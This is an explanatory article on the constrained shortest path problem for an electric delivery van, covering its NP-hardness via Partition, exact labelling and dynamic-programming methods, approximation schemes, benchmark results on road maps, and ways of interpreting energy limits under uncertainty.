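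| 4 | 7 minutes, 0 kWh | 0 minutes, 7 kWh |
| 5 | 8 minutes, 0 kWh | 0 minutes, 8 kWh |

A route that takes at most 15 minutes and uses at most 15 kWh exists exactly when the numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Each number counts once, as either minutes or kWh, so the two totals always add up to 30. If neither total is above 15, both must be 15, so the minutes and the kWh form an even split. Conversely, any even split gives such a route. Here 4 + 5 + 6 = 7 + 8, so the van can take 15 minutes on the first three segments and use 15 kWh on the last two.

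The numbers 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9 add up to 32, but no group of them sums to 16. On their chain, the fastest route within 16 kWh uses charge for 6 and 9 and takes 17 minutes. An exact method for constrained shortest paths can therefore answer any Partition question by building the chain, setting the charge limit to half the total, and checking whether the fastest time is also half the total. Building the chain takes hardly more work than copying out the numbers, so a fast method for routes would also solve Partition quickly.

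*Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), a textbook that works through a similar proof, stresses that the direction of the translation matters. Translating the route problem into Partition would not prove that the route problem is hard, since easy problems can often be written as special cases of hard ones. The proof also does not depend on roads that take no time, because adding 1 minute and 1 kWh to every road, and 5 to each limit, leaves all the answers unchanged.

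The same pairs of roads appear in *A Combination of Flow Shop Scheduling and the Shortest Path Problem* (2013), where the two numbers are a job's processing times on two machines. The original proof for routes seems to be folklore. According to *Hardness of Minimum Barrier Shrinkage and Minimum Installation Path* (2019), Garey and Johnson's standard catalogue of hard problems attributes it to Megiddo.

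Replacing the charge limit with a penalty on charge doesn't remove the difficulty. At a penalty of 1 minute per kWh, all 32 routes on a five-segment chain tie. The best bound any penalty gives is half the list's total, which is 15 minutes for the first list and 16 for the second. The duality gap is zero for the first list and one minute for the second. Finding out whether there is a gap is therefore as hard as Partition.

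### What NP-hard does and does not imply

Partition belongs to a class of problems called NP. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every yes answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. This means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n² or n³. For "is there a route within 15 minutes and 15 kWh?", the evidence is the route, and checking it means adding up its travel times and its energy use. A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. Partition is NP-hard, so the constrained shortest path problem is too, by the reduction from Partition.

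So a polynomial-time method for constrained routes would yield one for every problem in NP, including thousands of scheduling, packing and design problems that people have worked on for decades. Most experts believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. Whether one exists is the P versus NP question, where P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time.

*Transportation Network Analysis* compares two algorithms that can each handle at most 1,000 nodes in a given time. On a computer twice as fast, the one that takes n² steps can handle about 1,400 nodes, while the one that takes 2ⁿ steps can handle only 1,001.

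NP-hardness describes the worst case, though. If P and NP differ, no method is both exact and fast on *every* input, but real road maps needn't resemble a Partition chain. In *A Fast Exact Algorithm for the Resource Constrained Shortest Path Problem*, Ahmadi, Tack and colleagues solved all 440 of their benchmark problems exactly. NP-hardness also doesn't rule out fast methods whose answers are guaranteed to be close to the best.

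It also doesn't determine how slow an exact method has to be. Researchers long relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) for that. According to ETH, the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions with at most three variables each. Two papers refuted ETH in October 2026, one by OpenAI and one by Anthropic's model Claude, as *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) records.

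The refutation does not affect NP-hardness, because the new running times still grow faster than any polynomial. The new algorithms also have no practical use so far. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that algorithms of this type give no speedup on general 3-SAT until there are about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) argues that an older and weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, remains plausible and can support weaker forms of many results that relied on ETH.

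### Cases that stay easy

Much of the difficulty comes from having to choose whole things. In the *knapsack* problem, for example, each item has a weight and a value, and we choose the most valuable set that a bag can carry. Without the weight limit we would take everything, but the limit makes the problem NP-hard. *Transportation Network Analysis* proves this by reduction from Partition, making each number in the instance both the weight and the value of an item and setting the capacity to half the total.

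Suppose the van can carry 10 units of weight and has three parcels to choose from.

| Parcel | Weight | Value | Value per unit of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 30 | 5.0 |
| Q | 5 | 24 | 4.8 |
| R | 5 | 23 | 4.6 |

If we could split the parcels, we would load them in order of value per unit, taking all of P and four fifths of Q for a total value of 49.2. If they have to stay whole, the best load is Q and R, worth 47, which leaves out P even though it has the highest value per unit. We could not have found this load with a rule that assesses each parcel separately.

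The sand version is a linear program, meaning that quantities are divisible and the objective and limits are all weighted sums. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, and adding a limit only adds one inequality. Bringmann, Kulik and Węgrzycki (2026), in *Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximating Vector Knapsack*, use the fact that when items are divisible, a knapsack with d budgets has a best solution that splits at most d of them, so with one budget at most one sack has to be split.

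A van can't take a fraction of a route, but several vans can share an energy limit. If two vans travel the chain for 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9, and one uses minutes wherever the other uses kWh, they average 16 minutes and 16 kWh per van. A single van limited to 16 kWh needs 17 minutes. Bismuth and Segal-Halevi (2026), in *An Approximation Notion between P and FPTAS*, use the same trick to prove that the best average over many copies of a Partition problem is always half the total of its numbers. Computing that average only requires adding the numbers and dividing by two, but deciding whether a single copy can match it is NP-hard.

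Some limits on whole routes also leave the problem easy. Dumitrescu and Boland note that the problem is hard even in a network without loops, but easy if every road uses the same amount of the limited resource or if every road costs the same. For example, if a route can have at most six roads, each road uses one unit of the limit. The computer then only has to store six records for each place: the best time using one road, two roads and so on up to six.

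### One budget in whole numbers

The same idea works for any resource that comes in whole units. Let T(v, b) be the shortest time in which the van can reach place v using at most b kWh. At the depot T is zero for every b. For any other place,

T(v, b) = the smallest value of T(u, b − c) + t,

taken over all roads into v that use no more than b kWh, where u is the place the road comes from, t is its time and c is its charge. If there is no such road, v is out of reach with b kWh.

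In the village example, the last road uses 25 of the 45 kWh, so T(customer, 45) = T(village, 20) + 30. Only the lane gets the van to the village on 20 kWh, so T(village, 20) is 40 minutes and T(customer, 45) is 70 minutes. The swap argument works again because it now applies only to routes that reach the same place within the same allowance.

On the Partition chain for 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, the van can use either 8 minutes or 8 kWh on the last segment. If it uses the minutes, it has all 15 kWh for the first four segments, which then take 7 minutes, for a total of 15 minutes. If it uses the kWh, it has 7 kWh left for the first four segments, which then take 15 minutes, again for a total of 15. The table therefore gives both routes that correspond to the even split.

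The table needs one column for each level of charge, so the work is roughly the number of roads times the budget. *SETH-Based Lower Bounds for Subset Sum and Bicriteria Path* (Abboud, Bringmann and colleagues, 2017) credits this method to a 1966 paper by Joksch. It can take far less work than checking every route. With 50 numbers below 100, half the total is at most 2,475, so the table has at most about 124,000 entries, whereas the chain has more than a million billion routes.

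This doesn't contradict NP-hardness, because the budget can be enormous even when the input is short. Recording the van's 45 kWh as 45,000 watt-hours adds only three digits to the input but gives the table a thousand times as many columns. An algorithm is *pseudo-polynomial* if its running time is polynomial in the size of the numbers rather than in how many digits they have. On the doubling chain with 50 segments, the numbers are so large that the table could need as many columns as there are routes. The hard cases therefore need very large or very precise numbers, and battery measurements don't have fifteen digits of precision.

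Whether a much faster exact method exists is now a more open question. Abboud and colleagues proved that no exact method could take substantially less time than the number of roads multiplied by the budget, but their proof assumed a stronger version of ETH, which was disproved along with ETH itself. *Faster Approximation Algorithms for Restricted Shortest Paths in Directed Graphs* (Ashvinkumar, Bernstein and Karczmarz, 2024) cites a similar result for limits on the number of roads. That result assumed that min-plus convolution, a basic operation on lists of numbers, always takes roughly quadratic time, which new algorithms for whole numbers also disproved in 2026. Disproving these assumptions doesn't provide a faster method for routes, but it removes the main reasons for thinking that there isn't one.

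### Coming within a chosen percentage

If the numbers are too precise for the table, we can round the times. Rounding the charges could make an infeasible route look feasible. The method also swaps the roles of time and charge in the table, which now stores the least charge with which the van can reach each place within each time allowance.

Suppose we know that the fastest feasible trip takes between 60 and 120 minutes and that no useful route has more than ten roads. The map gives times in seconds, so a table up to 120 minutes would need 7,200 columns. If an answer within 10 per cent of the best is good enough, we can allow an error of 6 minutes, since the best time is at least 60, or 0.6 minutes for each of the ten roads. So we measure each road's time in units of 0.6 minutes and round down, which reduces the table to 200 columns. We then take the smallest rounded time at which the stored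 charge is at most 45 kWh.

The route stays within the charge limit because the charges were never rounded. Its rounded time is no higher than that of the true best route, and rounding down removed less than 0.6 minutes from each of at most ten roads, so it is less than 6 minutes slower than the best. For example, a route of ten 7.2-minute roads and a route of ten 7.7-minute roads both round to 120 units, so the method may return the second, which takes 77 minutes instead of 72. That is about 7 per cent longer, within the guaranteed 10 per cent. The table would have the same number of columns even if the map stored times in milliseconds.

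Someone still has to supply the range of 60 to 120 minutes. Dumitrescu and Boland explain how Hassin, who in 1992 gave the first approximation methods designed directly for this problem, found such a range. His method starts with any lower and upper bound on the best time and takes the square root of their product. It then uses a coarsely rounded table to test whether a feasible route takes about that long or less. If one does, the square root replaces the upper bound, and otherwise it replaces the lower bound, apart from a small allowance for rounding. If the upper bound was 65,536 times the lower one, the ratio falls to roughly 256, then 16, then 4, then 2, so about four tests are enough.

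A method like this is a *fully polynomial-time approximation scheme*, or FPTAS. The user picks any error ε, and the running time is polynomial in the input size and 1/ε. Lorenz and Raz published a faster one in 2001. Ashvinkumar and colleagues describe its running time as roughly the number of roads times the number of places, divided by ε, so halving the error about doubles the time. On the van's original four routes, a scheme with an error of 10 per cent could return C, which at 80 minutes is about 5.3 per cent slower than B, but a scheme with an error of 5 per cent would have to return B.

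Other schemes find a route at least as fast as the fastest one within the limit, but their route may exceed the limit by a small percentage. This suits a spending target better than a battery. For the van, the scheme can be given a lower limit. With a limit of 44.5 kWh and an error of 1 per cent, the route uses at most 44.945 kWh, but the scheme may miss a faster route that needs 44.8 kWh.

Allowing small errors in both time and charge makes much faster methods possible. *A Deterministic Near-Linear Time Approximation Algorithm for Restricted Shortest Paths* (Ashvinkumar, 2026) begins with a simple one. It guesses the best time, writes each road's time as a fraction of the guess and its charge as a fraction of the budget, adds the two fractions, and finds the ordinary shortest path using these sums. A route that meets both the guess and the budget totals at most 2, and any route that totals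 at most 2 has at most twice the guessed time and at most twice the budgeted charge. The method raises the guess until some route totals at most 2. For the van, route C is the first to do so, at a guess of 60 minutes, where it scores 80/60 + 30/45 = 2. The method will never return B, because the method's score is a weighted sum.

To get closer, Ashvinkumar replaces the sum with a probability based on two imaginary alarms. One goes off at random as time passes, on average after the guessed time. The other goes off at random as the van uses charge, on average after it has used the full budget. A route's score is the chance that neither alarm goes off. With purely random alarms, the score depends only on the sum, so a route that takes the guessed time and uses the full budget scores the same as one that takes twice the time and uses no charge. If each alarm instead needs two random ticks to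 go off, the first route scores about 16 per cent and the second about 9. Requiring more ticks makes the alarms more regular and separates the two routes' scores more sharply.

The work this method requires grows almost in proportion to the number of roads, which is close to the least possible. But it also grows with 1/ε⁹, where ε is the allowed error, and for an error of 10 per cent that factor is a billion. Ashvinkumar, who worked out the algorithm with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, did not try to reduce the factor and says it can certainly be reduced.

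### More than one budget

With a single budget, we can easily check whether a feasible route exists by finding the route that uses the least charge and comparing that amount with the limit. A second budget can make this check hard. Suppose the van must arrive within 15 minutes, use no more than 15 kWh, and pay as little as possible in tolls. On the Partition chain, finding *any* feasible route means splitting the numbers evenly, so it is NP-hard whatever the tolls are.

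Rounding the objective can't help here. A method that guaranteed a route within both limits at no more than a thousand times the lowest toll would still have to find a feasible route, and so would solve Partition. The remaining guarantees allow the route to exceed the limits slightly. Ashvinkumar's method extends to several resources in this way, although each extra resource multiplies the computation by another 1/ε⁴.

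The exact methods also slow down as budgets are added. A table for two budgets needs a column for every pair of levels, and five budgets with 46 levels each would need about 206 million columns. The label method discards fewer partial routes, because each added budget gives a route another way to avoid being dominated. The second lane to the village, at 45 minutes and 20 kWh, was dominated by the first, but if the first lane charges a toll and the second is free, the computer has to keep both. Ren, Rubinstein and colleagues, in *ERCA*, describe the large number of such incomparable partial routes as a basic challenge in solving the problem exactly.

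Knapsack is easier, since an empty bag meets every limit, but its guarantees weaken as well. For one budget, Ibarra and Kim gave an FPTAS in 1975, and the dependence of the running time on the error ε has kept improving. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *A Note on Truly Subquadratic Time FPTAS for Knapsack*, trace it from (1/ε)⁴ to (1/ε)² and to their own (1/ε)^1.981. For an error of 1 per cent, those factors are 100 million, 10,000 and about 9,200. The last improvement is small, but it goes below the quadratic barrier that the assumption about min-plus convolution had seemed to impose.

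With two budgets, there is no FPTAS unless P = NP, a result that *Fine Grained Lower Bounds for Multidimensional Knapsack* (2024) traces to the early 1980s. Bringmann and colleagues describe a short construction that shows why. Suppose we want to know whether any three of the numbers −7, 1, 2 and 5 add up to zero. Each number a becomes an item worth 1, with a first weight of 1 + a/10 and a second weight of 1 − a/10, and both capacities are 3.

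| Number | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| −7 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The items for −7, 2 and 5 together weigh exactly 3 on both scales, so all three fit. Three items whose numbers have a positive sum would exceed the first budget, and three with a negative sum would exceed the second. The bag can therefore hold three items only if their numbers add up to zero. The same construction works for any group size k. For n items, an FPTAS could get the error below 1/n in polynomial time, and since every item is worth 1, its answer would be exact. We could then use it to determine whether any k numbers add up to zero, which is NP-hard when k can grow with the list.

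Two budgets still allow a weaker kind of approximation scheme. It runs in polynomial time for each fixed error, but the power of n in its running time rises as the allowed error shrinks. Bringmann and colleagues reduced that power substantially, the first improvement in over 25 years.

| Permitted loss of value | Best earlier method | Bringmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | n⁶ | n² |
| 10% | n¹⁸ | n⁵ |
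| 1% | n¹⁹⁸ | n⁵⁰ |

These figures leave out constant and logarithmic factors. With 100 items and a permitted loss of 10 per cent, they give about 10¹⁰ steps instead of 10³⁶. At 1 per cent the new method is still far too slow to be practical, and a much better one is unlikely soon. Earlier proofs that the power must keep rising in proportion to 1/ε no longer apply, because they assumed ETH, which has been refuted. But Bringmann and colleagues also show that approximating knapsack with two budgets takes essentially the same power of n as finding k numbers that add up to zero, with k just below 1/ε. In 2026 other researchers found faster algorithms for that problem when k is odd, but the gain was less than a factor of n^0.1.

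## How are these problems solved, and how large can they be?

Although the problem is NP-hard, programs find exact answers on maps with millions of junctions. Labelling algorithms are the most successful, according to *Learning Dominant States in Elementary Resource Constrained Shortest Path Problems* (Basso and Salani, 2026). Much of the recent progress comes from discarding labels earlier or comparing them faster.

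### Labelling, step by step

The map below adds a town to the earlier village example. The van again starts with 45 kWh.

| Road | Time (minutes) | Charge (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Depot to village, main road | 30 | 25 |
| Depot to village, lane | 40 | 15 |
| Depot to village, back lane | 45 | 20 |
| Depot to town | 20 | 30 |
| Town to village | 15 | 5 |
| Town to customer | 25 | 20 |
| Village to customer | 30 | 25 |

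Besides the time and charge of a partial route, each label records the label it came from, so that the program can read off the whole route at the end. The algorithm keeps a queue of labels and repeats these steps:

1. Take the label with the shortest time out of the queue. If it is at the customer, stop.
2. Extend it along every road out of that place, adding the road's time and charge.
3. Discard new labels that use more than 45 kWh, then compare the labels at each place and discard any that another one dominates.

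The first label is at the depot, with 0 minutes and 0 kWh. Extending it gives one label at the town (20 minutes, 30 kWh) and three at the village. The lane dominates the back lane, so two village labels remain. The town's label has the shortest time, so it comes next. Continuing from the town to the customer would take 50 kWh in total, which is over the limit. Going from the town to the village would bring the total to 35 minutes and 35 kWh, but the main road reaches the village in less time and with less energy. The main road's label comes next, and continuing from it to the customer would also take 50 kWh in total. That leaves the lane, which gets the van to the customer in 70 minutes with 40 kWh.

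As with Dijkstra's algorithm, no label still in the queue can lead to a faster route, so the search can stop there. Discarding dominated labels is safe because a van that reaches the village at least as early and with at least as much charge can take any onward route the other van could.

With a single limit, checking for dominance takes one comparison. Labels at a place come out of the queue in order of time, so each is at least as slow as the ones before it. A new label is worth keeping only if it uses less charge than the last label kept there. With a second limit, such as a cap on tolls, one comparison is no longer enough, and the program may have to compare the label with many others kept there. Ren and colleagues therefore store the labels at each place in a search tree, which speeds up the comparison.

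### Lower bounds from a backward search

The algorithm explored the town and the main road unnecessarily, since neither could lead to the customer within 45 kWh. The program can detect this in advance by searching backwards from the customer. It runs Dijkstra's algorithm once for charge and once for time to find the least charge and the least time needed to reach the customer from each place. These are 25 kWh and 30 minutes from the village, and 20 kWh and 25 minutes from the town. In a larger map, the two figures for a place may come from different routes, but no route from there can use less charge or take less time than they indicate.

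A van that reaches the town has used 30 kWh and needs at least 20 more, so the program discards the town's label immediately. It discards the main road's label for the same reason. Only the lane is left, so the search goes straight from the depot to the village to the customer.

The bound on time also changes the order of the search. The plain algorithm would extend a label 20 minutes from the depot in the wrong direction before one 30 minutes away in the right direction. A* search instead takes the label with the smallest sum of time so far and the bound on time to go. If the first label still needs at least 60 minutes and the second at least 10, their sums are 80 and 40, so A* extends the second. Because the bound never exceeds the true time to go, the first label A* takes out at the customer still gives the fastest feasible route.

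### Pricing the charge and closing the gap

An older approach, Lagrangian relaxation, replaces the limit with a penalty for each unit of the limited resource used. Basso and Salani list it among the early methods, combined with a search through near-shortest paths. The classic example is Gabriel Handler and Israel Zang's *A Dual Algorithm for the Constrained Shortest Path Problem* (1980). It finds the penalty that gives the best lower bound, using only a series of ordinary shortest-path searches. It then closes the duality gap by listing routes in order of their scores with the penalty included.

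For the original four routes, the best multiplier is 1 minute per kWh, which gives the earlier bound of 65 minutes. The list is then as follows.

| Route | Time + (charge − 45) | Within 45 kWh? | Fastest feasible time so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65 | No | none |
| C | 65 | Yes | 80 |
| B | 73 | Yes | 76 |
| D | 85 | Yes | 76 |

A feasible route takes at least as many minutes as its score. When the program reaches D in the list, with a score of 85, every remaining feasible route must therefore take at least 85 minutes, so the program can stop and choose B, which takes 76. The program finds B third in the list, although no weight would put it first.

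This works well if few routes score between the lower bound and the answer. On the Partition chain for 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9, all 32 routes tie just below the best feasible time, so the program has to list them all. The problem is milder on road maps, where every detour around a block adds another route with nearly the same score. Labelling avoids much of this repetition, since one comparison at a junction can rule out every route that continues from the worse label.

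### How large the maps can be

Ahmadi, Raith and Jalili (2025), in *Resource Constrained Pathfinding with A\*, and Negative Weights*, tested an exact labelling method on four American road maps, the largest with just over a million junctions. They used 100 trips on each map and allowed up to an hour of computing per trip on a single processor core. The aim was to minimise distance subject to limits on travel time and on a figure based on how many roads meet at each junction. The harder tests also limited the number of road segments.

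Each limit was set between the least any route could use and the amount the shortest route used. For example, if the quickest route takes 40 minutes and the shortest takes 60, a tight limit would be 42 minutes and a loose one 58.

They compared their method with Ren and colleagues' 2023 method and with a two-way search that Thomas and colleagues published in 2019. A two-way search works from both ends, allows each side half of one resource, and joins the partial routes where they meet. This can greatly reduce the number of labels. On the doubling chain with 20 segments, each half ends with 1,024 labels instead of about a million.

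The table shows how many of the 100 trips each method solved.

| Map | Limits | New method | 2023 method | 2019 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 2 | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| San Francisco Bay | 2 | 100 | 99 | 92 |
| Colorado | 2 | 100 | 92 | 78 |
| Florida | 2 | 99 | 41 | 32 |
| New York | 3 | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| San Francisco Bay | 3 | 100 | 88 | 74 |
| Colorado | 3 | 99 | 73 | 66 |
| Florida | 3 | 72 | 22 | 20 |

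The new method is faster mainly because its comparisons take less computation. It first checks a label against the one most recently kept at the same place, which is often enough to discard it. It puts off the full comparison until the label comes out of the queue, and many labels never do. With three limits on the Colorado map, it solved about 70 of the trips within ten seconds each, while the 2023 method needed more than 1,000 seconds to solve as many.

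The comparison has some weaknesses. Ahmadi and colleagues could not get the original code for the 2019 method, so they wrote their own version. Two of the three limits were artificial, because the maps record only distance and time. But adding a third limit clearly cut the new method's score on the largest map, from 99 to 72, even though the roads were the same.

The number of junctions is a poor guide to difficulty. In *APULSE*, Soares and Grilo (2025) planned routes for an unmanned ground vehicle across 30 square kilometres of a Portuguese military training area, which they divided into a grid of only 46,655 points. The vehicle had to minimise its risk of detection or destruction within a time budget. The chance of getting through is the product of the chances at each point, so they took logarithms to turn it into a sum. On the longest trip, two exact two-way methods failed to finish within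 ten minutes, whatever the budget. Soares and Grilo suspect that the grid is the cause, because a vehicle can move in up to eight directions from each point, which creates many almost equally good routes.

Their own method limits the number of labels, so it can't guarantee an exact answer. It divides the time budget into up to 8,192 slots and, for each place and slot, keeps only the label with the lowest risk. A discarded label may be slightly faster than the one kept, and so the only one that could still meet the deadline. This affected the result in one of 26 tests, where the route was 0.0025 per cent worse than the best. With a budget 10 per cent above the shortest possible time, the longest trip took 1.2 seconds to plan, compared with 60 seconds for an exact one-way search. With a budget of twice the shortest time, both methods took about 50 seconds.

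Fast answers also make it practical to try several limits. In one example, a 30-minute limit gave the vehicle a 2.3 per cent chance of getting through, and adding ten minutes raised that chance to 12.1 per cent.

### Batteries that run flat and fill up

So far the van has only used charge, but an electric vehicle recovers some energy when it brakes or drives downhill. Baum and colleagues assign negative consumption to roads where the vehicle gains charge overall. The vehicle can't use a road that would take its charge below zero, and any charge beyond the battery's capacity is lost.

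These rules mean that adding up consumption is no longer enough. Suppose a van with a full 45 kWh battery must make a climb that uses 47 kWh and a descent that returns 5 kWh. The net use is 42 kWh, but the trip is impossible in either order. If the climb comes first, the battery runs flat before the top. If the descent comes first, the full battery can't store the 5 kWh, so the climb still needs more energy than the van has. With a climb of 43 kWh, both orders are possible, but the van ends with 7 kWh if it climbs first and only 2 kWh if it descends first.

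The program can handle this by storing the battery's remaining charge in each label and applying both rules after every road. One label then dominates another if it is at least as early and has at least as much charge. Discarding the dominated label is still safe, because extra charge never makes a later road impassable. Driving in a loop doesn't help, since no loop returns more energy than it uses.

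Drivers can also save energy by slowing down. Drawing each road once for every speed creates too many labels, so Baum and colleagues give each road a curve that shows the energy needed to cover it in a given time. When one road follows another, the program combines their curves by splitting the total time between them in the way that uses the least energy. As with the workshop's chairs and tables, an extra minute should then save as much energy on one road as on the other, unless a speed limit prevents it. A single label can hold the combined curve for a whole route.

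Using the curves is more accurate and much faster than using separate speeds. For a very small battery of 2 kWh, separate speeds at 20 km/h intervals took 175 seconds per trip on average, and the curves took 0.05 seconds.

Baum and colleagues also measured the effect of planning with fixed speeds. They planned 100 trips in Germany with a 16 kWh battery, using both adjustable and fixed speeds. Fixed speeds gave the best answer for only half of the trips. On average the trips took 6.7 per cent longer than necessary, and the worst took 48 per cent longer. These figures understate the effect, because the team chose only destinations that the car could reach at fixed speeds. In a separate test with the 2 kWh battery, fixed speeds put 23 per cent of the destinations out of reach.

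Fixing the speeds raised the average planning time from 2.7 to 8.2 seconds. When drivers can't slow down, the only way to save energy is to take different roads, so the program has to keep labels for many more detours.

### Why a few trips take most of the time

To plan longer trips, Baum and colleagues prepare the map in advance. They remove many minor junctions and add shortcuts that carry the combined curves of the roads they replace. This takes about half an hour for Germany, with 4.7 million junctions, and three hours for Europe, with 22 million.

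They then planned 1,000 trips in Germany for a 64 kWh battery, using energy data based on a small Peugeot. The median planning time was 1.9 seconds, but the mean was 335 seconds. The faster half of the trips therefore took less than 0.3 per cent of the total computing time. On the European map, the plan for one trip was still unfinished after ten hours.

These times are for a simple A* bound, the least driving time to the destination with unlimited charge. A better bound also accounts for the remaining charge, since a car with little charge left will have to drive slowly or take a detour.

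| Bound | Median (seconds) | Mean (seconds) | Standard deviation (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.9 | 335 | 1,304 |
| Better | 11.5 | 12.4 | 3.0 |

The better bound makes a typical trip six times slower to plan, because computing it takes almost 12 seconds. But it removes nearly all of the very long runs. A planner with two processor cores could run both versions and take whichever answer comes first.

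These results show that NP-hardness is a poor guide to how hard a particular trip is to solve, because inputs that slow down one exact method need not slow down another. Most of the slow trips in Germany were slow because the simple bound guided the search poorly, and a better bound made them manageable.

The trips that take longest to plan tend to be of medium length, where the car can reach the destination but not by the fastest route. If the destination is close, the fastest route is usually feasible and the search goes straight to it. If it is very far away, the backward search shows that the battery can't last. Planning therefore doesn't always take longer for longer trips or larger maps.

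Small changes to the data can affect the running time more than the size of the map does. With the same roads and battery but a different vehicle model, which includes the power drawn by equipment such as air conditioning, the mean time with the simple bound fell from 335 seconds to 0.17 seconds. Baum and colleagues attribute the difference to the share of roads on which the car gains energy, which fell from 12 to 8 per cent.

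An application that must always answer within a few seconds may have to accept an approximate route. Baum and colleagues tested a version of their algorithm that ignores energy savings below 0.1 per cent of the battery's capacity. It cut the mean running time from 335 to 2 seconds and found a feasible route for 98 per cent of the trips. On average, those routes were 0.6 per cent slower than the best route, and in the worst case 12 per cent slower.

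### Parallel, bucket-based and learned variants

Constrained shortest-path problems also arise as steps in solving larger problems. For example, software that plans deliveries for a fleet may solve thousands of them, each time looking for another promising route within a vehicle's working hours and capacity. Speed therefore matters even on small networks.

Extending labels on several processors at once is difficult because they may try to change the list at the same place. In *A Parallel Pull Labelling Algorithm for the Resource Constrained Shortest Path Problem*, Petersen and Spoorendonk (2026) avoid this by sorting the labels at each place into *buckets*, each covering a short interval of time. The interval is no longer than the travel time of the quickest road in or out of that place. A processor starts on a bucket only when every bucket that could supply labels to that bucket is complete,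 and then collects the labels it needs from them. Since finished buckets never change, any number of processors can read them safely.

Processing buckets in parallel, together with a two-way search and instructions that compare a new label with eight others at once, made hard problems about 18 times faster to solve. The parallel processing alone made them three to five times faster, on a machine that can run 32 threads at once. More processors would not necessarily help, because some buckets have to wait for others. The tests used 56 standard delivery-planning cases in three versions, which differed in how thoroughly the program checked for repeat visits to the same customer. In the most thorough version, 3 of the 56 were still unsolved after two minutes.

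An 18-fold gain is useful in practice, but on the doubling chain it would allow only about four more segments in the same time.

Petersen and Spoorendonk work for a company that sells such software, and the rival program in their comparison, about half as fast, is Spoorendonk's own. That program is at least open to inspection. Spoorendonk (2026) reports in *bucket-graph-spprc* that it solves the same kind of problem 1.3 to 2.35 times faster than PathWyse, the main open-source alternative. The program contains no new algorithm, but it uses backward bounds to rule out whole buckets instead of single labels.

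To see how much of the work is avoidable, Basso and Salani recorded every label that PathWyse created while solving 41 problems, about 1.2 billion in total. Only 0.89 per cent were never dominated. The number of labels also depends heavily on the order of the search. In a related test, finishing all the labels at one place before moving to the next took 51 seconds, while always extending the most promising label anywhere took 146 seconds and created more than three times as many labels.

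They then trained a classifier to predict from a label's basic features, such as its cost and the resources used so far, whether another label would dominate it. On problems it had not seen, it correctly classified 86 per cent of the labels worth keeping and 85 per cent of the rest. Training it on an earlier, simplified round of the same problem raised these figures to 98 and 92 per cent. It was less accurate on labels that had passed the first dominance check, where a prediction would save the most work, and classified only three quarters of those correctly on unseen problems.

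Because labels worth keeping are so rare, even the 85 per cent figure means that only about one in twenty of the labels the classifier marks as worth keeping would be worth keeping. The classifier would also reject about one in seven of the good labels, any of which could be part of the best route. An exact solver could therefore use the predictions to decide which labels to extend first, but not which to discard. Basso and Salani have not yet built the classifier into a solver, so it isn't clear whether the better order would save more time than the predictions take.

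## What should a limit mean when outcomes are uncertain?

So far, every route has needed a known amount of charge. But a headwind can raise that amount, so a driver with 45 kWh may not know whether a route is feasible. Suppose the weather is calm on 80 per cent of days, with a headwind on 15 per cent and a gale on 5 per cent. The driver must choose among four new routes before knowing the weather.

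| Route | Time (minutes) | kWh if calm | kWh in headwind | kWh in gale | Average kWh | Chance of needing over 45 | Average kWh on worst 10% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 55 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 42.5 | 20% | 55 |
| Ridge road | 65 | 36 | 42 | 60 | 38.1 | 5% | 51 |
| Valley road | 75 | 34 | 40 | 48 | 35.6 | 5% | 44 |
| Town road | 85 | 30 | 35 | 44 | 31.5 | 0% | 39.5 |

"At most 45 kWh" now has at least four readings, and each leads to a different route.

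- A limit on the average requires the mean charge to be at most 45 kWh. The fastest route that meets it is the motorway.
- A *chance limit* requires the probability of needing more than 45 kWh to be at most some tolerance. With a tolerance of 10 per cent, the answer is the ridge road.
- A limit on the average of the worst cases looks only at, say, the worst 10 per cent of days, which here means every gale and a third of the headwinds. The mean over those days is the *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR. Keeping it to 45 kWh leads to the valley road.
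- A limit that must never be broken has to hold in every case the model includes. Only the town road qualifies.

### What each reading allows

A limit on the average suits quantities that can offset one another. If a depot buys electricity by the month, a light day makes up for a heavy one. But a van's battery has to last each trip. The earlier 65-minute blend, which uses route A three times in four and route C otherwise, meets the limit on average but strands the van on 75 per cent of trips. The 15 kWh left over after a trip on C can't help a van that is stuck on A.

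A chance limit restricts how often failures happen, whatever their size, so the ridge road would be just as acceptable if a gale raised the charge it needs to 600 kWh. The driver can also use up the tolerance on purpose. With a 10 per cent tolerance and the original routes, taking A on one trip in ten and B on the rest cuts the average time from 76 to 74.4 minutes, but the driver knowingly runs the battery flat on about every tenth trip.

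CVaR does take the size of a failure into account. It is also stricter than a chance limit with the same percentage: if more than 10 per cent of days needed over 45 kWh, then all of the worst 10 per cent would, and so would their average. For calculation, Rockafellar and Uryasev showed in 2000 that CVaR at tolerance α is the smallest value, over all numbers t, of

t + (1/α) × the average of max(charge − t, 0).

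For the ridge road, the best t is 42 kWh. Energy use exceeds this by 18 kWh on the 5 per cent of days with a gale, so the average excess over all days is 0.9 kWh. Dividing by 0.1 gives 9, so CVaR is 42 + 9 = 51 kWh. With a list of weather cases and energy use that is linear in the decision variables, this formula turns the limit into ordinary linear inequalities.

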